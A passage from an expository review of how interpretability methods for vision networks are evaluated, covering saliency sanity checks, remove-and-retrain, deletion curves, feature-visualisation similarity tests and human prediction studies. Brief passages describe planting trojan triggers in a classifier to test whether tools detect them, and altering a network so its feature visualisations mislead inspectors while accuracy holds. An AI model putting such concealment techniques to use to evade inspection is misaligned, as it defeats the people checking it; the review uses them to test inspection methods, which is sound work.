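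By 2025 this combination was no longer standard. Two studies of vision transformers from that year, "Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model" and the work of Han and colleagues, interpret sparse features using patches of real images. Activation maximisation is still used, however. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) train one autoencoder on several vision networks at once and maximise the same feature in each network to compare the resulting images. Most of the change has been in what researchers inspect. Optimised images are now one of several ways to look at a feature, and researchers often use another way first.

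### Images for living neurons

*Curve Detectors* mentions in passing that a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex responded strongly to a circular shape with short lines sticking out of it, much like the odd lines around the curves in the feature visualisations. Two groups had made this sort of comparison experimentally the year before.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice while the animals saw natural images, and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. They then used activation maximisation on the network's predictions for individual neurons, and showed the resulting images to the same mice. The neurons responded significantly more strongly to these images than to control images. Many of the images had shapes that are common in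 natural scenes and more complicated than the small striped patches that textbooks say neurons in this area prefer.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, did something similar with macaques and a later visual area, V4. They tried to drive individual recording sites beyond their strongest response to natural images, and at most of the targeted sites they exceeded it, typically by about 40%. They also tried the harder task of activating one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and gained some control, though far from complete.

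To confirm that an image strongly activates a unit in an artificial network, one simply runs the network on the image and reads the activation. A living neuron has no accessible weights and no gradient, so activation maximisation is applied to a network fitted to model the neuron. The search might exploit a quirk of the fitted network, for example by producing speckle that raises the activation for no reason a person can see. The neuron does not share those quirks, so if it responds strongly to the image, the search must have found something about the neuron itself. If it doesn't, the problem could be in either the fit or the search.

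The results are therefore evidence against the suspicion that activation maximisation finds only quirks of one set of weights. They provide less evidence about whether people interpret the images correctly, since a neuron can respond strongly to a picture that everyone misreads.

They also depend on the fitted network making good predictions for images unlike those it learned from. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the responses of mouse neurons to natural videos. Encouragingly, it also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, and they confirmed these predictions with new recordings. This result supports the surrogate's predictions but does not directly support the maximised images.

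### How often does inspection succeed?

A single well-checked case is enough to show that something exists. Unit 1257 is a reason to be careful with CLIP regardless of how its other units behave, and the ten curve units show that some hidden units correspond to things a person could name. An engineer can still use a less thoroughly checked case, like the dumbbells, to decide what to test next.

Case reports are a poor guide to how often inspection works, because their authors choose what to write about. If someone publishes ten striking units, readers cannot tell whether they came from 12 attempts or 1,000. OpenAI states that most of the CLIP units were readily interpretable, but gives no count and no rule for what qualifies. Gorton acknowledges that she presents examples she believes are typical, without trying to show systematically that they are.

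Covering every unit would solve the problem of selection, but each unit would be studied in less depth. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) sorts the units of the first five layers into groups, and so covers far more than the study of the ten curve units. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve units but spent months. At that rate, nobody will ever check a whole network by hand. Failed attempts would help to estimate a success rate, but they are seldom published. The search for a San Francisco unit is a rare exception.

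## Tests on networks: do the results reflect what the network learned?

A test on a network applies one fixed procedure to every map or image a method produces, so it gives a better idea of how the method does in general than case reports, which cover units their authors picked. But nobody has a list of correct answers to compare the results with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which inputs matter to a network would not need to estimate them. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They scramble the network and see whether the map changes, remove the pixels the map marks, or build a network whose answer they already know.

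### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the minimal requirement that if a saliency map shows what a network learned, destroying what the network learned should change the map.

Their parameter test replaces trained weights with random ones. One version starts at the output layer and works down until the whole network is random, and another randomises only a single layer. After each step, they recompute the map for the same image and compare it with the original. Their data test shuffles the training labels and trains a network of the same architecture on them until it fits more than 95%, which it can only do by memorising them. On new images, this network does no better than guessing. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't be showing how images relate to labels.

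The main measure is rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels in two maps. It is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues computed it with both signed and absolute values.

The tested methods include guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient, except that the backward pass also sets negative values to zero at every unit that computes max(0, s). Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's map in the last convolutional layer, multiplies the map by that average, and adds up the results to get a coarse heatmap. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the outputs of the two methods.

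The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed clearly in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the parameter test on every architecture and dataset, with maps that hardly changed however much of the network was random. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, which would look plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures. A crisp outline of a bird in a saliency map may therefore reflect only the edges in the image.

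After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the bird was still visible in the maps from integrated gradients and from the simpler product of gradient and input. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A linear model with two inputs shows how both can happen. With weights (1, −1) and input (0.9, 0.1), the product of gradient and input is (0.9, −0.1). With weights (−1, 1), it is (−0.9, 0.1). Every sign has flipped, but the absolute values are the same, and the brighter pixel dominates both maps.

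A map that fails the parameter test doesn't depend on the weights, which rules it out for some purposes, such as finding faults in them. Passing means much less, since any formula that turned the weights into an arbitrary pattern would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier. After randomisation, the classifier's maps had a low correlation with the originals (somewhat higher for Pearson correlation than for rank correlation), and the paper concludes that the salient regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

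*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the parameter test also depends on the task and the data. If an image shows a single digit on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network's weights are. The paper therefore uses images with more than one object, only one of which determines the label. One network learned to name the shape in each image and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted the right object in each case and looked different from those of a random network. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

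That result strengthens the case for guided backpropagation but doesn't refute the earlier one. The guided maps show which object matters when that depends on the weights, but within a single object they may still show much the same outline for any weights.

### Removing pixels and training again

If a map ranks the pixels well, removing the highest-ranked ones should damage the predictions most. The obvious way to test this is to grey out those pixels and run the network again. Hooker and colleagues objected that a photograph full of grey dots is unlike anything the network has seen, so the accuracy may fall because the image is strange and not because it has lost information. Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, deals with this by training a new network:

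1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. The shares range from 10% to 90%.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

They did this for three image collections, trained five networks for each setting, and compared every method with a random ranking and with an edge filter.

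The random ranking shows how much retraining matters. The original network had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore occurred because it had not been trained on images like these.

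Hooker and colleagues also checked the benchmark on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features on top. When they removed features in this order without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as if the ranking had been good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

The common methods did poorly. The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking, and ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map. Two related methods did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the slopes from each noisy copy of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the slopes across the copies.

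The gradient passes the randomisation tests but does no better than chance on this benchmark. These findings are compatible, because a map can depend on the weights without ranking the pixels usefully for the benchmark. The gradient measures the response to a small change, while the benchmark erases pixels.

More seriously, the new network is not the one the map describes. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and the original network uses only x1. A faithful map puts x1 first. When x1 is removed, a new network learns the same thing from x2 and loses no accuracy, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone, and they test several levels of removal partly for this reason. That helps detect redundancy, but it doesn't reveal which copy the original network used.

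Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a map can improve its score by losing information about the network. A simplified version of their counterexample has two pixels, each black or white at random, and a label that always equals the first. Suppose a badly trained network relies on the second pixel. A faithful map ranks that pixel highest. Removing it leaves the first pixel, which still gives the label, so a new network is always right and the map gets the worst possible score. A map that ranks the first pixel highest, whatever the network, gets the best possible score.

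They then looked for the same effect with real images by blurring each map before using it, or replacing each value with the largest one nearby. Both operations use only the map, so by the data processing inequality, neither can add information about the network. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the largest-value filter did so in 74. In ROAD, a later variant of the benchmark designed to reduce such distortions, the figures were 78 and 76. Some of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive.

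The reason is probably the shape of the holes. Using a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues compared holes made of scattered random pixels with a single random rectangular hole of the same total area.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

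Removing a rectangle of pixels looks like a much better explanation than removing pixels at random, even though neither uses the network. If half of the pixels are removed at random, the neighbours of each missing pixel still show roughly what was there, whereas a rectangle can remove a bird's whole head. Blurry maps produce holes that are more like rectangles.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported this problem. On a set of small photographs, removing the pixels selected by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone, while Grad-CAM scored near the top. The paper's own method scored slightly lower than Grad-CAM, but smoothing its maps closed the gap. A similar effect may explain part of the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, though it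 is hard to tell how much.

Remove-and-retrain can thus show that a map highlights pixels containing information about the label that the rest of the image lacks. It doesn't show whether the inspected network used those pixels, which is what matters for inspection.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests the original network, without retraining. It removes parts of the image in order of importance, records the network's confidence after each step, and reports the area under the confidence curve. If the map is good, confidence falls quickly, so a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the most important parts first, so a larger area is better. Both need only a few dozen runs of the network per image, which is much less computation than remove-and-retrain.

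A network cannot run on an image with missing pixels, so the test must replace deleted pixels with some value, and the choice of value can reverse the test's result. The toy network gives y = 1.0 at the input (0.7, 0.6). The table shows what happens when a map ranks x1 or x2 first and a deleted input is replaced with 0 or 0.5.

| Deleted first | y after each step, filling with 0 | Area | y after each step, filling with 0.5 | Area |
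|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.0, 0.6, 0 | 0.55 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.725 |
| x2 | 1.0, 0.4, 0 | 0.45 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.825 |

The map that ranks x2 first scores better when deleted inputs are filled with 0, and the other map scores better when they are filled with 0.5. The gradient at this input is exactly (2, 1), so x1 has the larger slope. Even integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) rank x1 first, with 0.7 against 0.3. Deletion with zeros disagrees because setting x1 to 0 switches on h2, which is otherwise inactive here. Both results are correct, as with finite differences of different sizes, so a poor deletion score is not evidence that a gradient map is wrong about slopes.

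Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much this matters for a current medical model, a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches in four ways. Two filled the patch with black or white, using values far outside the range of the scans. A third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, removed the patch from the transformer's calculations, so nothing had to replace it. These are some of the deletion areas, averaged over the three classes.

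| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention across its layers, and HiResCAM is Grad-CAM without the averaging of gradients. All three methods score close to random with black patches, where HiResCAM is slightly worse than random, and clearly better with attention masking. A researcher who tried only black patches might conclude that none of these maps reflects the network.

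Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods changes too. At the top, the only change is that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places. They differ by about 0.01 or less and their confidence intervals overlap widely, so I would put little weight on which ranks first. The collapse towards random is the stronger finding.

Grad-CAM explains one chosen class, while a plain map of the transformer's attention is the same for every class. Poolpol and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM with its maps averaged over all three classes. Its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 of a random order. Part of Grad-CAM's lead over attention maps may therefore come from its maps being specific to one class.

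Attention masking seems the best of the four because it needs no invented pixel values, but it only works for transformers. The study also covers only one network, which got 57% of its test scans right. As Poolpol and colleagues say, a map should be faithful to a mediocre network too, but the ranking of methods might differ for a better one.

### Criteria that disagree

Agreeing on what fills the gaps would not settle the matter, because different criteria can prefer opposite explanations of the same output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for several pairs of criteria. Two of them judge a set of highlighted words:

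sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the highlighted words), where lower is better

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except the highlighted words), where higher is better

Here s is the model's score for its prediction. Suppose a model scores how positive a review is, adding 0.5 if the review contains "excellent", "superb" or both, and 0.4 if it contains "recommended". A review with all three words has s = 0.9.

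| Highlighted word | Score with only that word | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "recommended" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both measures are calculated exactly, but they rank the two words differently. "Excellent" ranks higher on sufficiency because it supports more of the score by itself, while "recommended" ranks higher on comprehensiveness because nothing else in the review can replace it.

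Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that they test different claims. Some test whether the numbers in a map predict how the score changes. Others, including deletion measures, test whether disturbing the marked features changes the score. A third group, including insertion, tests whether the marked features are enough to keep the score high. In the researchers' view, a "faithful" explanation must be accurate about the model, but the word doesn't specify what the explanation claims. A heatmap doesn't state what it claims, so whoever evaluates it has to choose a claim and defend the choice.

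The setting sometimes helps researchers choose replacement values. A US lender that rejects an applicant has to state its principal reasons, and the official guidance gives comparisons with other applicants as example methods. An approved applicant is therefore a sensible source of replacement values, unlike black patches in an MRI scan. But Shanklin and colleagues also find that the setting leaves some choices open in a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for notices stating these reasons.

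Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, are more optimistic that a single answer exists. They express ten metrics, including deletion and insertion, in one notation and prove that one kind of map is best on all ten. Given any two sets of features, this map assigns the larger total to the set whose removal changes the output more. The proof assumes that such a map exists, but none can exist for the review. Removing "recommended" changes the output more than removing "superb", so "recommended" needs the larger value. But removing "excellent" and "superb" together changes the output by 0.5, while removing "excellent" and "recommended" changes it by 0.4, so "superb" needs the larger value.

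Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce maps close to this ideal, and it had the best overall score on the ten metrics across 12 tasks. Its high score is unsurprising, because its training rewarded the kind of agreement that several of the metrics measure. I think Shanklin and colleagues have the stronger case in this disagreement, because someone has to choose wherever features duplicate or interact with each other, as pixels do.

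### Planted answers

Without a list of correct answers to check a method against, the most direct test is to put a cue into the training data, confirm that the network relies on it, and then check whether the method reveals it. For example, a researcher could add a yellow square to every training photograph of a bus. If the trained network then labels a dog with a yellow square as a bus, but not the same dog without the square, a faithful map of that prediction has to mark the square.

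The images with several objects in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* are a mild version of this, because the training task determines which object matters. In another of its tasks, the relevant part of the image was an espresso. Maps from the network trained to recognise the espresso marked only that part, while maps from other networks marked both parts of the image. These results are encouraging for plain saliency maps, but the case is rather easy because the candidates are large, separate and known in advance.

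In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration tested heatmaps on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known position. The heatmaps from one method, Ablation CAM, overlapped with the lesions much better than those from another, Eigen CAM. Lago and colleagues call this overlap plausibility and treat fidelity to the model as a separate criterion. They are right to, because knowing where the lesion is does not establish what the detector relies on. If the detector had learned to rely on some side effect of how the images are made, a faithful heatmap would miss the lesion and score badly for plausibility.

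Benchmarks with planted flaws avoid that problem, because the flaw is in the network. Casper and colleagues introduced a demanding one in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 trojans, hidden triggers that each cause a particular wrong label, in an image classifier. They then gave 16 attribution and saliency tools images that contained a trigger. The tools only had to mark the trigger, but they often failed. Casper and colleagues also tested seven synthesis tools, which construct images from the network as activation maximisation does, and none revealed the triggers reliably.

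The synthesis tools had the harder and more realistic task. A saliency map can only mark a cue in an existing image. Someone who has never seen the trigger has no image containing it, and would need a method that can produce the trigger from the network alone.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks that verifiably relied on an artefact in the data, then tested whether explanations would expose it to a user who didn't know what to look for. Attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap can mark the background, but it cannot show that the network is responding to how sharp the background is. The maps could also suggest that a network relied on an artefact when it did not.

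Planted flaws give the clearest evidence that a method fails, since both the cue and the network's reliance on it are certain. They are less useful for estimating how often a method would succeed in practice, because a planted cue is usually single and strong, while an accidental flaw may be faint or spread over many directions in a layer. A method that misses a strong planted cue will probably miss fainter flaws too, but finding the cue is weaker evidence that it would find them.

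### Do feature visualisations take the same path as photographs?

Scrambling and deletion tests suit maps of a given photograph. A feature visualisation isn't such a map, so Geirhos and colleagues designed a test for it. They argue that if a visualisation explains how a network processes photographs of cats, the network should process the visualisation and those photographs in much the same way.

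A high final activation doesn't guarantee that an optimised input reflects what the network learned. In the toy network, (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.4) both give y = 1. The output comes entirely from h2 at (0, 1) and entirely from h1 at (0.8, 0.4), with the other unit at zero in each case. If all real inputs were like (0.8, 0.4), an optimised input at (0, 1) would highlight h2, a unit that does nothing in normal use.

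The test uses units in the output layer because their correct response is known. For example, the "cat" unit should respond to cats. The test compares activations in each earlier layer as follows.

1. Run two photographs of the same class through the network, and compute the rank correlation between their activations in the layer. The average over many pairs is s_same, the most one could expect from a good visualisation.
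2. Do the same for photographs of different classes. This gives s_diff, the similarity of unrelated images.
3. Do the same for photographs of a class and visualisations of that class, which gives s_vis.
4. Rescale the result:

scaled similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A value of 1 means the visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of something else are. For example, if s_same is 0.5, s_diff is 0.3 and s_vis is 0.32, the scaled similarity is 0.1. The rescaling is necessary because any two images are somewhat similar, and how similar they are varies from layer to layer.

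Geirhos and colleagues applied the test to InceptionV1, using visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' Fourier method. Comparing all the photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and used a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs the network misclassified and layers in which s_same and s_diff were almost equal.

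The scaled similarity is close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, which means that in those layers a visualisation of a cat is about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza are. The similarity rises only in the last third. Some rise is inevitable, because the search optimises the image to activate the class unit, and this requires suitable activations in the layers just below. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

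Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain why visualisations score low. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with two further sets of photographs, one of which, NINCO, contains only kinds of object that the network never learned. Even in NINCO, photographs of the same kind of object were more similar to each other than visualisations were to ordinary photographs of their class, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues allow that visualisations might still be far more unfamiliar to the network than anything in NINCO.

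A good visualisation could arguably score somewhat below 1, because photographs of cats also share sofas and carpets, which an optimised image is supposed to leave out. It could also differ from photographs in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colours, as Geirhos and colleagues accept. A value near 0 in the middle layers is harder to justify, because units there are supposed to respond to parts of objects, and a visualisation of a cat should share some of those parts with photographs of cats.

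They describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, and give a convincing example. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would activate the same units as the photographs and so pass, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. The test compares activations and doesn't show which part of a picture is responsible for them. Removing the cow or the grass from the picture would be a better way to find out.

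The result does not necessarily apply to hidden units. The evidence for the curve detectors in the same network includes more than visualisations. Hidden units also have no class labels to determine which photographs belong together. One could use the photographs that activate a unit most, but the score would depend on how many were included. The test does undermine the habit of treating a picture of an output class as a guide to how the network recognises that class.

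Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. This advice rests partly on theorems about what a maximum can reveal.

They also recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method should run the similarity test, but it is hard to find a later method that has been tested this way. VITAL's published scores measure something else, how recognisable its images are. VITAL would be worth testing, but it matches activations to those of real photographs, so a high similarity score would partly reflect that matching. The scores at layers it does not match would be more informative.

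## Experiments with people: do the images help anyone predict a unit?

Feature visualisations are for people to look at, but randomisation and deletion tests involve no people. If a picture teaches someone what a unit responds to, that person should be able to predict how strongly new images will activate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, expresses this as a difference between two probabilities:

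utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second probability matters because people can often guess well without any explanation.

### Choosing the more active image

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' Fourier method help people predict how hidden units in InceptionV1 respond.

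1. The participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. The references are either all synthetic or all photographs. In a control condition there are none.
2. Two new photographs appear, one from the top of the channel's range of activations and one from the bottom.
3. The participant picks the one that seems more likely to activate the channel strongly, and says how confident they are.

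This design is called two-alternative forced choice. Participants have to pick one of the two images even when they don't know the answer, so pure guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with none. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. Synthetic images helped a lot, but photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended only as a baseline, helped more.

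A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of references. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With nine strong and nine weak references, it was 72% and 91%. The 72% is ten points below the first experiment's result for the same presentation, so the exact figures are uncertain, but accuracy was higher with photographs in all four presentations.

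Borowski and colleagues also compared channels that looked easy to interpret with channels picked at random. The hand-picked channels gave slightly better results, but the difference was not significant. This is some evidence that published galleries are not very unrepresentative, although ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

People who knew convolutional networks did no better than lay people in this experiment, but expertise may still be useful for inspection. The experts answered the same short trials as everyone else, whereas the study of the curve detectors took months. An experiment of this kind can't show how much feature visualisations contribute to longer studies like that one.

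One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict activations for ordinary photographs. But the task doesn't test the supposed advantage of synthetic images, which is that they can show whether a unit responds to the lawn mower or to the grass around it. If every reference and every strongly activating test image shows both, a participant can choose correctly without knowing which one matters.

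### Covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether the images help people predict a channel's activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square in an average colour, such as grey-brown. In one copy the square lowers the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activates the channel more. For example, someone who has learned that a channel responds to the mower in a photograph rather than the grass should pick the copy with the mower visible.

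Fifty crowdworkers took part in each of five conditions, again using InceptionV1. Accuracy was 60% without references and 67% with synthetic images. It was about the same, 66% to 67%, with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. By the formula above, the utility of synthetic images was only about seven points. Two of the researchers also took the test as experts and scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers.

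Participants without references probably reached 60% through common sense, since always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives 63% and requires no knowledge of the channel. Measured against a baseline of 50%, the benefit of the pictures would have appeared more than twice as large as it was.

Part of the low accuracy comes from the task. A square of fixed size can't cover a feature precisely, and for some photographs the two squares changed the activation by similar amounts. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two changes differed more. But these problems affect all five conditions, so they don't explain why synthetic images had no clear advantage in the task that should have suited them best.

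*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar occlusion test, with 174 participants, of MACO, the method that fixes the magnitudes of an image's frequencies. Both the type of visualisation and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly. However, the units came from the output layer, and anyone who recognises a picture of a lawn mower can pick the copy with the mower visible. The result is therefore weak evidence about hidden units that respond to something without a familiar name.

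### Strong activations make the task easier

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, again asked people to choose between two whole photographs, but on a much larger scale. They tested 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowdworkers, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all the networks. Accuracy was lower with synthetic references in every network tested with them, though the vision transformers were not. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't improve accuracy, and the newest architectures scored below GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

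The 80% accuracy applies only to the most and least activating photographs in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs, starting from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. They tested two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained as part of CLIP. Accuracy with natural references dropped sharply even at the first step. With synthetic references, it fell close to chance.

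Extreme test images can make an explanation seem better than it is, as the toy unit h2 = max(0, x2 − x1) shows. Suppose someone wrongly believes that h2 responds to large x2. Asked which of (0, 1) and (1, 0) activates h2 more, they correctly pick (0, 1), where h2 is 1 rather than 0, just as someone with the right description would. Asked the same about (0.2, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.9), they wrongly pick the second, where h2 is 0, over the first, where it is 0.4.

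Testing people on moderate activations could be unfair if a unit responds to something different at that level. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate group of strong responses. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a unit that responds to both cats and cars could still have a smooth distribution if its activations for the two overlap.

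The easy version of the test also doesn't reliably identify the units that people understand best. Some units that scored high on extreme photographs also scored high on harder ones, but others did not. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a similar pattern for features from sparse autoencoders. Features with high overall accuracy stayed accurate at all levels of activation, but for the others accuracy dropped more steeply towards the weakly activating examples. Part of this contrast is inevitable, because the comparison groups features by their accuracy.

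### Choosing by elimination

Participants can also get the right answer by ruling out the wrong one. If all the weakly activating references show maize, and one of the two test photographs does too, the other is probably correct, whatever the unit responds to. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments said that the weak references were important to their decisions.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry little information about what activates the unit. Accuracy should then have been about 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

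In the 2023 experiment, participants' accuracy was 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. But a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points (57.5%) and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of a possible 46.4 (56.9%), so by this measure the two networks are practically equal. The control experiment is good evidence against ranking networks by raw accuracy, but weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

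Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong option. Participants saw a MACO image for a sparse-autoencoder feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where it is active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers 377 participants and six vision transformers.

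To score a click, Colin and colleagues find the proportion p of the heatmap's pixels that have at most the clicked value. They compare this with p_μ, the corresponding proportion for the heatmap's average value:

score = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

If p_μ is 0.7, for example, a click with p = 0.85 scores 0.75. A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues wrongly describe as chance level. With p_μ at 0.7, clicks spread evenly over the image would average 0.4. This particular flaw doesn't favour features with a small active area, since random clicks score lower for them.

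These are the median click scores in per cent, how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were, and how confident people felt.

| Network | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
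| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which people adapt to many tasks, and they learned from captions or unlabelled images. All four did worse than ViT-B, which is the same size. Networks whose features are active in small areas tended to be easier to interpret, but this correlation is tentative because it is based on only six networks. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between how localised a single unit's activation is and how well people predict it.

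The heatmaps used for scoring are estimates from a sensitivity method. Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with HSIC maps and got broadly the same ranking of networks, so the result doesn't depend on one method, though it could still depend on an error that both methods share.

### Ratings and free descriptions

DINOv2 has the highest confidence in the table and the lowest score in both other columns. This is a problem for studies that ask people whether they find a feature understandable. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 students spent about two hours looking at features and rated whether each was interpretable with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Their answers show whether people think they see a pattern, but not whether that pattern predicts the feature's activation.

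Görgün and colleagues mainly used ratings to test VITAL, which matches the activations of real images instead of maximising a unit. Their study had 58 participants and three parts:

- In the first, participants read a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture matched it.
- In the second, they rated how well a picture for a hidden unit matched image patches that strongly activate the unit.
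- In the third, they saw a picture of a class without its name and described it in a word or short phrase. A text model then measured how close the description was to the correct name.

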